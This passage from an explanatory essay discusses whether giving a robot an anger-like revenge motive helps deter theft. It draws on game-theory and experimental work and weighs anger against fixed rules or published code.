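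In the earlier trust game, anger raises the avenger's loss from an accidental betrayal from 1 to 1.6. When others can observe the desire for revenge exactly, a desire only slightly stronger than c deters betrayal as well as a much stronger one and leads to a smaller loss after an accident. But if others sometimes misjudge it, a person whose desire barely exceeds c will sometimes look like an easy target, so a stronger desire may be worth the larger loss after an accident.

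A feud can do even more harm, because each side may treat the other's revenge as a new offence. A threat might also anger its target into doing the forbidden thing. Dufwenberg and colleagues prove that this cannot be a stable outcome with fixed choices in their game. If the person making the threat fully expected defiance and punishment, the defiance would cause no frustration, and so no desire to punish. This result gives limited reassurance about real disputes, where the two sides may hold mistaken beliefs about each other and anger may make those mistakes more likely. In *Anger and Strategic Behavior*, Proto and Castagnetti angered some participants before a game that requires players to anticipate one another's choices, and found that the angered participants reasoned less well.

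A builder also has to decide whether the planner can suppress the anger. Suppose the planner alone controls the damper that made willpower possible in the discussion of Sripada. After a theft, the planner compares a loss of 9 from chasing with a loss of 6 from letting the looter go, and switches the anger off. A looter who knows about the damper will rob the robot. Anger deters only if the planner cannot cancel it at the last moment, but the same restriction stops the planner from calling off a pointless chase.

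A planner that can commit directly may not need anger. The philosopher David Gauthier proposed that rational agents can be "constrained maximizers", who keep agreements with others like themselves even when they would gain by breaking them. *Emotions as strategic signals* argues that Frank's theory depends on a version of this idea, and that the idea has not survived criticism. One difficulty is that an agent who really prefers revenge is no longer playing the original game, since its payoffs have changed. If so, anger does not show how an agent can rationally act against its preferences. The robot's builder only needs an explanation of why having different preferences could be useful, which anger still provides.

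A builder can supply those preferences without a separate emotion component. Friedman and Singh's avenger maximises a single objective, which gains a term for revenge after a betrayal. The builder could give the planner a permanent bonus of 4 for chasing thieves, or write a rule that it must always chase them, and publish the code. The looter would have the same reason to stay away, as long as he could verify that the robot was running that code and that nobody could change it after the theft. An anger component might respond to provocations the builder never listed, such as someone cutting the robot's power cable, but it might also send the robot after a medic who had picked up the supplies by mistake.
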